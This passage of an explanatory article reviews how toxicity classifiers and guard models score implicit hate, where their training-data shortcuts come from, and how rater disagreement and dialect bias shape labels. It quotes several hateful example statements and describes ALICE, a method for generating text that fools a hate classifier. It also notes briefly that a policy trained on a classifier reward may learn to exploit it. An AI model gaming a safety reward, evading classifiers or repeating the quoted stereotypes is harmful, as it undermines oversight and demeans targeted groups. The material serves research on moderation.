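# Automated toxicity classifiers: how they handle implicit hate, and why several are combined when they serve as rewards

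## What a toxicity classifier measures and what implicit hate is

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how abusive or hateful a text is, usually from 0 to 1. Websites use these programs to sort comments. AI developers use them to clean training data, to grade what their language models write, and sometimes to train the models. The classifiers have particular trouble with hate that contains no slurs or swear words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services and found that all five missed too much of it. The services also flagged replies that oppose hate, and slurs that a targeted group has reclaimed.

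### Toxicity, hate speech and implicit hate

Toxicity is a broad term for rude, disrespectful or abusive language, whether or not it targets a group. The best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, an online service that scores text for other programs. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition depends partly on a comment's effect on a reader but doesn't specify which reader.

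Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexuality. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar working definition but notes that international human rights law has no universal one. The makers of classifiers therefore choose their own definitions, which differ. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free scoring service, lists eight protected characteristics and classes hateful remarks about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) also protects age and veteran status. "Veterans are all scroungers" would therefore count as hate speech under Google's list and as harassment under OpenAI's.

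Implicit hate is hate speech without slurs or open abuse. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or circumlocution, that disparages a protected group or spreads prejudice about it. Much later work uses this definition. Three invented comments show how implicit hate differs from toxicity.

| Comment | Toxic? | Hate speech? |
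|---|---|---|
| "This recipe is garbage and whoever wrote it is a clown." | Yes | No |
| "Immigrants are always welcome at our table. We just count the spoons afterwards." | Depends on the reader | Yes, implicit |
| "'Immigrants are thieves' is a stupid lie and you should be ashamed of repeating it." | Somewhat rude | No, it opposes hate |

The second comment is politely worded, and a reader who misses the hint may find nothing wrong with it, but an immigrant reading it might well leave the discussion. Researchers often treat hate speech as a subset of toxicity. That can be right under Jigsaw's definition, but only if the imagined reader is someone the comment targets. The third comment is counter-speech, a reply that opposes hate, but it looks worse on the surface than the comment about spoons because it repeats a hateful claim word for word and adds an insult.

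ElSherief and colleagues sorted implicit hate into six types, mostly by what the message conveys:

- grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism
- incitement, which flaunts the in-group's power or praises known hate groups
- inferiority, which ranks one group below another
- irony
- stereotypes and misinformation
- threats, including threats to take away rights

They give "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" as an example of inferiority language, though no word in it is offensive. The six types covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in their sample, but the sample came from American hate groups on Twitter, and the list reflects this. *Cracking the Code* (2025) uses Chinese and English data and instead classifies implicit hate by how it is disguised: irony, metaphor, pun, argot (in-group slang), abbreviation or idiom. The two schemes are compatible,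 since a stereotype can be expressed as a pun. A classifier that has learned the stereotype may still not recognise the pun.

### From text to score to decision

A slide from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, shows what happens to the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" A typical modern classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding tokens. A final layer reduces the result to one raw number *z* per label, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*z*), converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 2.2 gives 0.9.

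On the slide, the comment scores 0.9 for toxicity, 0.4 each for insult and profanity, 0.2 for identity attack, and 0.1 each for severe toxicity, threat and sexual explicitness. The text is very probably toxic but probably not hate speech. The identity attack score is therefore the one to use for finding hate speech, though it is still only a stand-in. Many studies have used the general toxicity score instead, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the API.

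Using a toxicity score to make decisions requires a threshold, the value above which a text counts as toxic. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to a comment system for websites, lists a default of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores above that gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the system holds it for a human moderator. "Shut up. You're an idiot!" would trigger the warning at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.95.

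### Misses, false alarms and calibration

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which 50 are harmful, and a classifier with some fixed threshold sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Harmless | 40 (false alarms) | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A miss is a harmful text that the classifier scores as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it scores as harmful. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues call the resulting failures under-moderation and over-moderation. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 30 of 70, or 43%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Many papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.50 here. Accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare. This classifier labels 94% of the comments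 correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly.

Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer harmless comments but miss more attacks. At a stricter setting, it might flag only 25 comments, 20 of them correctly. Precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 40%. The better setting depends on whether wrongly deleting a comment or missing an attack does more damage, which is for the forum's owners to decide.

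Recall is also an average, so the table above doesn't show which kinds of harmful comment a classifier misses. Suppose 30 of the 50 harmful comments contain open abuse and 20 are implicit hate. A classifier that catches all of the open abuse and none of the implicit hate would produce this table, and so would one that catches 60% of each.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80 in 100 texts scoring around 0.8 are harmful. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic, which is a slightly different definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute that the score tracks either reader agreement or the prevalence of harm. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, and hardly any real forum has that proportion of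 toxic comments.

The difference is large. If a score of 0.8 is exactly right on the half-and-half dataset, toxic texts with that score outnumber harmless ones by 4 to 1. On a forum where 5% of texts are toxic, harmless texts are 19 times as common as toxic ones. If the classifier scores each kind of text as it did before, the ratio of toxic to harmless texts at 0.8 becomes 4 to 19, so only about 17% of texts with that score are toxic.

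OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced scores calibrated to the likelihood that a text belongs to a given category. But OpenAI plans to keep replacing the model behind the service, and it warns developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration when it does.

### The classifiers in use

The oldest design still in wide use is the fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a fairly small language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a numerical summary of it, and fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples. The standard open example is Detoxify, from the company Unitary. According to its documentation page, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary trained Detoxify's three versions on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran between 2018 and 2020, with comments from Wikipedia and the Civil Comments platform.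 Unitary also warns there that a comment containing swear words is likely to be classified as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Encoders are fast and need little compute. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports a typical delay under 30 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 tokens.

Hosted services run the classifier on the provider's computers, and the user sees only the scores. Perspective API opened in 2017, was free, covered 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. It became the default measuring tool for research on online abuse and then on language models, and this dependence later made results hard to compare. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will stay active only until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate directly to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective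 scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that later classifiers can be compared against a fixed reference.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is the obvious free substitute among hosted services. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures the model's accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The figure is 0.790 for hate, 0.832 for harassment and 0.950 for sexual content. Hate looks harder to detect, but this measure also falls when a category is rare in the test data, which may explain part of the gap.

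A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta established this approach in *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on data from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score. Users can rewrite the list of categories without retraining the model, which they can't do with a classifier that has fixed labels.

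ShieldGemma works similarly but answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates one stated rule. With the settings that Google used in its tests, the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as its first. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. This measures the model's confidence in a word, and nothing in the formula guarantees calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists miscalibration and overconfidence among the known weaknesses of guard models, particularly when users try to trick the system.

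*WildGuard* (2024) describes a guard model that also detects refusals, meaning responses in which an assistant declines to help. This is useful when a model learns to be harmless by declining everything. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a middle label, "controversial", for texts whose status depends on context or on whose rules apply. Users can count those texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis test prompts, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set the order reverses, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The model is the same, so the reversal comes from the test sets' different thresholds for harm. Qwen3Guard also puts hate speech into one broad category with insults, defamation and other "unethical acts", so its category label cannot separate hate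 from rudeness.

Guard models are usually much larger than encoders, but the distinction between the two is becoming less clear. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report that their encoder, which has 0.3 billion parameters and accepts descriptions of its categories as input, approaches the accuracy of guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a text, so it needs no special training. Google's team used GPT-4 this way as a comparison for ShieldGemma and found that it also marked 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment. The team acknowledges that ShieldGemma had the advantage of training on Google's own definitions, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the example shows that a judge can detect harm without distinguishing what kind it is.

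### What the scores are for

The scores have four main uses. The original use is moderation, as in the comment system that holds back texts scoring above 0.8. In data filtering, developers score a body of text and remove what the classifier flags before training a language model on the rest. In evaluation, they score what a finished model writes. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to help evaluate outputs and reduce harmful training data. Of the papers that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective for filtering and 61 for evaluating language models.

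The fourth use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes responses, a program scores each one, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy, which is unrelated to the written policy in a guard model's prompt. In the simplest version that the Qwen Team tried, the reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the policy's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The team then evaluated the policy's safety with WildGuard and a larger Qwen model instead of Qwen3Guard, in case the policy had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard.

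## The training data and the shortcuts classifiers learn from it

A toxicity classifier learns to recognize hate from labelled examples, and hateful examples are hard to collect because most of what people write online is harmless. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) drew 37,611 comments at random from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and only 0.9% contained a personal attack. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 attacks has to pay people to read about 111,000 comments. Most teams therefore look in places where abuse is more common. That choice affects what the classifier learns, because it learns any feature that happens to separate the hateful examples from the harmless ones.

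### Comment archives

Wulczyn and colleagues took five comments posted around the time of each block that Wikipedia had imposed on a user for personal attacks. Of these 78,126 comments, 16.9% were attacks. Adding a random sample of comments brought the dataset to 115,737, of which 11.7% were attacks. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment, and the majority judgment became its label. The workers were asked about personal attacks or harassment of any kind, so "you suck" gets the same label as racial abuse.

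Civil Comments is much larger. It comes from a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017 and whose archive was made public when it shut down. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, Jigsaw added toxicity labels and used the data for one of its public competitions. The dataset has about 1.8 million comments for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing. Comments are scored from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for each of six narrower labels, including insult, threat and identity attack.

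Jigsaw's team describes the labelling in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Raters also marked which groups 450,000 of the comments mention. Overall, 8% of comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention homosexual people. This imbalance comes from how people on those sites talked about these groups, not from searching for slurs to build the dataset, but a classifier can still learn it.

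### How a group's name raises the score

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

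Their figures show how the shortcut forms. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones, and 288 of those (3%) would contain "gay". The word would appear in 500 of the 100,000 comments overall, so about 58% of comments containing it would be toxic, compared with about 9% of the rest.

A very simple classifier might have this one word as its only clue. Training adjusts its numbers until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Comments without the word then score 0.09, which corresponds to a raw number *z* of about −2.3, and comments with it score 0.58, or a *z* of 0.3. The difference, about 2.6, is the word's weight, which the classifier adds to *z* every time the word appears, including in "I am a gay man". The word gets this weight even though nobody labelled the word itself as an insult.

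A real classifier can attribute some of the toxicity to the insults around the word, and a neural network can also use context. But by the same arithmetic, the training data contained only about 270 harmless comments with the word "gay", so treating them all as toxic added little to the network's training loss. Toxic comments also tend to be short, which raises a five-word sentence's score.

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding harmless examples. They took 4,620 texts containing the worst-affected identity terms from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the whole dataset. They balanced short and long texts separately. They assumed article text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 examples found that 99.5% were. As a control, they trained a second classifier with 4,620 random article texts instead.

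The team tested both on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I hate all [group]" and "[group] people are just like everyone else". The differences in false-alarm rate between identity terms shrank by 29% in total with the targeted texts and grew by 5% with the random texts. On normal comments, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random toxic text outscores a random harmless one, barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959. These are good results for 3.6% more data and almost no extra labelling, though large differences between terms remained.

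Borkan and colleagues later compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which included this remedy. The first model scored a toxic template sentence about another group above a harmless one containing "homosexual" only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The sixth did so 91% of the time. On real comments, the gains were mostly limited to those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. The remedy seems to work mainly for the terms and text lengths that Jigsaw chose to balance.

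Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) warn in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* that using a classifier with this shortcut as a reward steers a language model away from mentioning minority groups at all.

### Keyword searches and prolific authors

Researchers usually collected hateful tweets by searching Twitter for them. ElSherief and colleagues compared the resulting datasets and counted how many hateful texts in each contain swear words.

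| How the texts were found | Texts | Labelled hateful | Hateful texts with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, words from Hatebase (a list of hate terms) | 24,802 | 5.0% | 69.8% |
| Twitter, offensive terms | 80,000 | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| Twitter, sexist and racist terms | 16,914 | 31.7% | 17.6% |
| Gab (a far-right social network), random sample | 27,665 | 9.1% | 28.2% |
| Twitter, hate-group accounts (Latent Hatred) | 22,584 | 39.6% | 3.2% |

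A search for slurs can't return a post that has none, so labellers would never see the comment about counting the spoons, even if they would readily have called it hateful. In the first two datasets, about seven in ten hateful tweets contain a swear word, so a classifier can do well on them by learning a list of words. In the random sample from Gab, 28% of hateful posts contain one. Gab's users are not typical, but the comparison suggests that the searches missed a lot of hate.

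The third row, a dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, is an exception, since few of its hateful tweets contain swear words. But one author wrote 90% of its racist tweets, according to Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, who take the figure from *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019). A classifier trained on these tweets can learn that person's favourite topics and turns of phrase. If researchers split the tweets at random into training and test data, that author's tweets appear in both, and the classifier can seem to recognise racism when it is only recognising the author.

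Wiegand and colleagues found that published scores on popular datasets dropped a lot under more realistic conditions that reduced biases in the data. The drop was largest for datasets built by targeted searches. It was also larger for datasets with more implicit abuse, probably because a classifier with no slurs to learn from relies more on accidental clues such as topic and author.

### Hate groups and offensive jokes

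ElSherief and colleagues built Latent Hatred to capture the posts that keyword searches miss. They picked the three most-followed Twitter accounts from each of eight types of American hate group. They collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 and kept those containing words typical of each ideology. Then they removed anything openly abusive, using two lists of offensive words and HateSonar, a classifier built on the first dataset in the table.

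Crowd workers sorted a sample into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, and trained assistants assigned the implicit tweets to the six types. This left 4,153 implicit tweets, including only 57 threats and 134 cases of irony. To add examples of the rare types, the team trained a classifier on these tweets and used it to find more candidates, and took others from existing datasets. This brought the total to 6,346. For each one, two people wrote down the targeted group and the implied meaning. For example, one tweet tells a Mexican reader that people come to a white-majority country "because you couldn't build it", and its implied meaning is recorded as "mexicans are incompetent".

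HateSonar had an F1 of 44 out of 100 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets in the Latent Hatred dataset, and Perspective had 55. An encoder trained on that dataset reached 69. Training on open abuse evidently transfers badly to implicit hate, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to HateSonar because the team had already removed every tweet that HateSonar marked as offensive.

Classifiers still learned shortcuts after the swear words were removed. ElSherief and colleagues found that their own classifiers flagged too many harmless tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black". The classifiers also tended to treat any discussion of diversity as white grievance, and talk of war as incitement. Hate groups write about these subjects a lot, often hatefully, so the subject alone predicts the label quite well.

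*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier dataset of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, in which workers wrote out what posts implied. The workers marked whether each post was offensive or sexual, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it targeted a group. For posts that targeted a group, they named the group, wrote out the stereotype and judged whether the author seemed to belong to the group. In their scheme, "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

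The question about the author is unusual and useful, since it bears on reclaimed slurs, but workers answered yes only about 5% of the time. The choice of sources is a weakness, because more than 10,000 of the posts come from one Reddit forum for dark jokes. ElSherief and colleagues point out that 31% of the dataset consists of questions that set up a mean joke, so a classifier could learn to treat the set-up itself as a sign of toxicity.

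### Machine-generated statements

When a dataset's hateful examples mention a group more often than its harmless ones do, researchers can write more harmless ones that mention the group. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups. Each group has roughly 10,000 to 11,600 statements labelled harmless and a similar number labelled toxic. By contrast, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in Social Bias Frames are toxic.

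The team gave GPT-3 a few example sentences about a group, and GPT-3 wrote a similar one. The harmless examples came from blogs and news articles, and the hateful ones from a white-supremacist forum and Reddit. The team then added the best outputs to the pool of examples. As a result, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

For 14,174 of the statements, the team also used a method called ALICE to make them hard to classify. ALICE ranks each possible next word by

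0.5 × log P(word) + 0.5 × log P(wrong label),

where the first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from HateBERT, an existing classifier that reads the text so far. After a hateful prompt, ALICE therefore favours words that make the statement look harmless, and after a harmless prompt it favours words that make it look toxic. In a test with 125 prompts, 26.4% of ALICE's statements fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% of ordinary ones.

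ToxiGen's weak point is its labels, which mark a statement as toxic if the prompt was toxic, whatever GPT-3 wrote. When people read the outputs from that test, they judged only 67.7% of the ordinary statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, and 40.3% of those from ALICE. The harmless labels were right more than 92% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 62 toxic prompts, but they suggest that tens of thousands of harmless statements in ToxiGen are labelled toxic. Since all of these statements are meant to mention a minority group, training on them could bring back some of the shortcut that the dataset was meant to remove.

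Training on ToxiGen still helped. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers on it and measured their AUC on three human-written datasets and on a part of ToxiGen that people had labelled. One of the human-written datasets, DynaHate, was made by having people try to write texts that a classifier gets wrong.

| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
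|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen (labelled by people) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The gains on human writing are much smaller than those on ToxiGen. HateBERT improved by 0.39 on GPT-3's statements but by only 0.07 on tweets from hate groups. Much of what it learned must be specific to ToxiGen, whose statements are single sentences of about 90 characters that mostly name the group outright. Hate groups on Twitter use hashtags, in-jokes and triple brackets around a word to mark someone as Jewish, which GPT-3 was unlikely to produce. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and a current model might follow the toxic prompts more faithfully or refuse them.

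### Shortcuts in newer systems

Identity terms still mislead classifiers after ten years of attention to the problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial moderation services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Outsiders can measure this reliance but can't trace it to its source. Perspective's models, for example, learned from 38 million records, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that Jigsaw never documented where the data came from or how people labelled it.

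Large language models learn from far more text than any of these datasets contain, but their scores can still depend on which group a sentence mentions. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to score the same sentence with different groups inserted. In their illustration, the sentence scores 0.88 with Black people as the target, 0.82 with immigrants and 0.69 with white people. When the scores vary too much, they use a second prompt, without retraining the model, to tell it to judge the message regardless of the group and keep its scores within 0.02 of each other. The new scores are 0.72, 0.73 and 0.71.

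The scores are now nearly equal, but the prompt specified that they should be, so this is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the group's name as a clue. It also doesn't establish that 0.72 is a better score for the sentence than 0.88. The method only works if a program can find and swap the group's name, which it can't do when a sentence only hints at its target.

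## Who labels the data, and how their judgements enter the score

People often disagree about whether a text is toxic, and the usual way of building a dataset hides their disagreement. Suppose a team gives five raters a definition of toxicity and asks them to label the comment "Immigrants are always welcome at our table. We just count the spoons afterwards." Three notice the insinuation and label it "toxic", while two see a harmless joke and label it "not toxic". The team stores the majority label, "toxic", which is also what it stores for a death threat that all five condemned. A classifier trained on these labels never receives the two dissenting answers. A slightly different definition, or a different five people, could have reversed the label.

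### What the instructions ask

One word in the instructions to raters can change which comments are labelled toxic. Jigsaw's public definition for Perspective requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, the annotation scheme let raters apply the label if either condition held. Conversation AI likewise describes the first toxicity model as comparing a text with comments that people called toxic "or likely to make them leave a conversation".

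| Comment | Rude? | Likely to drive someone out? | Public definition | Annotation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult between friends who always talk like that | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| The comment about the spoons | Not openly | Yes, if the reader is an immigrant | Doubtful | Toxic |
| A slur aimed at another user | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Toxic |

The labels therefore cover more than the definition given to users of the score. Friendly rudeness counts as toxic, which adds false alarms. In principle, the looser scheme should help with implicit hate, since a rater can mark a polite comment as toxic if it would drive people away. But this only works if the rater belongs to the targeted group or has someone from that group in mind.

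Raters may also be poor at predicting who will leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on the site, so some toxic content apparently keeps readers there. Because Jigsaw never documented its labelling, outsiders can't tell how much any of this changed the scores.

### How a vote becomes a score

During training, a classifier adjusts its score *p* for each text to reduce a number called the loss. The standard loss for a label *y* is

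−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

A 3–2 vote stored as "toxic" sets *y* to 1. The loss is then 0.51 at a score of 0.6 and 0.05 at a score of 0.95, and it keeps falling as the score approaches 1. A soft label instead stores the share of votes, so *y* is 0.6. The loss is then lowest at a score of 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.23 at 0.95. A comment system with a threshold of 0.8 would hold the text back at a score near 1 and publish it at a score of 0.6.

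A real classifier learns from many similar texts, and the votes on them vary by chance. If 60% of all possible raters would call each text toxic, a random panel of five produces a toxic majority 68% of the time. The classifier fits those labels best by scoring such texts at 0.68. The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives these scores:

| Raters who would call the text toxic | Score learned from soft labels | Score learned from five-person majorities |
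|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Majority voting pushes scores towards the extremes. For implicit hate, the push towards the low end matters most, because an allusion that only a fifth of raters recognise scores almost as low as harmless text.

Experts' labels can be combined by rules other than a majority vote, and the choice of rule can change how much of a dataset counts as hateful. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset on misogyny, two to four experts labelled each of 450 posts. If every expert who labelled the post must find hate speech in it, 172 posts (38%) count as hateful. If one expert is enough, 288 (64%) do.

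*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether soft labels produce a better classifier. The team used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The team trained BERT, an older encoder, in three ways: on majority labels, on vote shares, and with a separate output for each of 106 raters, whose predictions they averaged.

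| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the workers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence in wrong answers on posts split between hate and offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the labels and that no change to the training can fix it. The accuracy figures don't fully support this, because they measure agreement with the majority of workers. If the workers split 2–1 on a post, a classifier that sides with the dissenter is marked wrong. Soft labels are meant to make a classifier less certain about disputed texts, and they did so modestly.

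The dissenting votes don't look careless either. The workers also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% highlighted mostly the same words. These pairs apparently noticed the same thing but disagreed about how bad it was.

### Dialect

Raters can also agree and still be wrong. African American English (AAE) is a group of varieties of American English common among Black speakers but not limited to them. In 2019 Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 0.95. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced this kind of error to the labels.

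Researchers used a program to estimate the dialect of each tweet, based on its words, in two large Twitter datasets labelled by crowd workers. In both datasets, tweets in African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. The classifier trained on tweets found with Hatebase terms wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, meaning English with words typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. It also passed 30.5% of the hateful, abusive or spam tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 4.2% of those in AAE.

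These rates are calculated as if the crowd workers' labels were correct. If the workers marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the actual false-alarm rate is even higher.

Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and others also saw instructions to consider the author's likely race. Five workers per condition judged each tweet, and each worker took part in only one condition. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

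| What the workers had to go on | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the information about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the workers themselves. The lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the tweets were the same in all three conditions, so a large part of the "offensive" label came from what the workers assumed about the author.

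*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports substantial racial bias in every dataset tested, often even between tweets that contain the same keyword. Adding more data, the usual remedy for a classifier's blind spots, would presumably teach the same bias if the new tweets were labelled in the same way. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out that African American English is a variety of English, which already has more data than any other language.

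### The raters' own beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied how labels vary with the rater. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were anti-Black but contained no swear words or slurs, so the results are directly relevant to implicit hate.

The team measured how strongly each attitude went with calling these five posts racist, on a scale from −1 to 1:

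| Rater's attitude | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, such as denying racial inequality | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

The raters' race mattered much less. On average, Black raters gave the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters gave them 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. A panel balanced only by race can therefore still fail to flag implicit racism.

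In a second study, which was closer to how teams build real datasets, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less racist. Conservative raters found posts in African American English (AAE) both more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Contrary to the team's expectations, Black and white raters did not differ in how they judged AAE. Hiring more Black raters may therefore do little to reduce dialect bias unless the instructions also explain the dialect.

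Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the team calls the comparison a pilot, so the result justifies little more than further study.

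Raters' personal experience also affects their judgements. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. These groups are among the readers a moderation system most needs to protect, but the other raters on a general panel will usually outvote them.

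### Why implicit hate divides raters

The percentage of texts on which raters agree exaggerates how well they agree about hate, because most texts are obviously harmless. For *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three trained raters each labelled 240,000 random tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but on average only 0.7% were hateful.

Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

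κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

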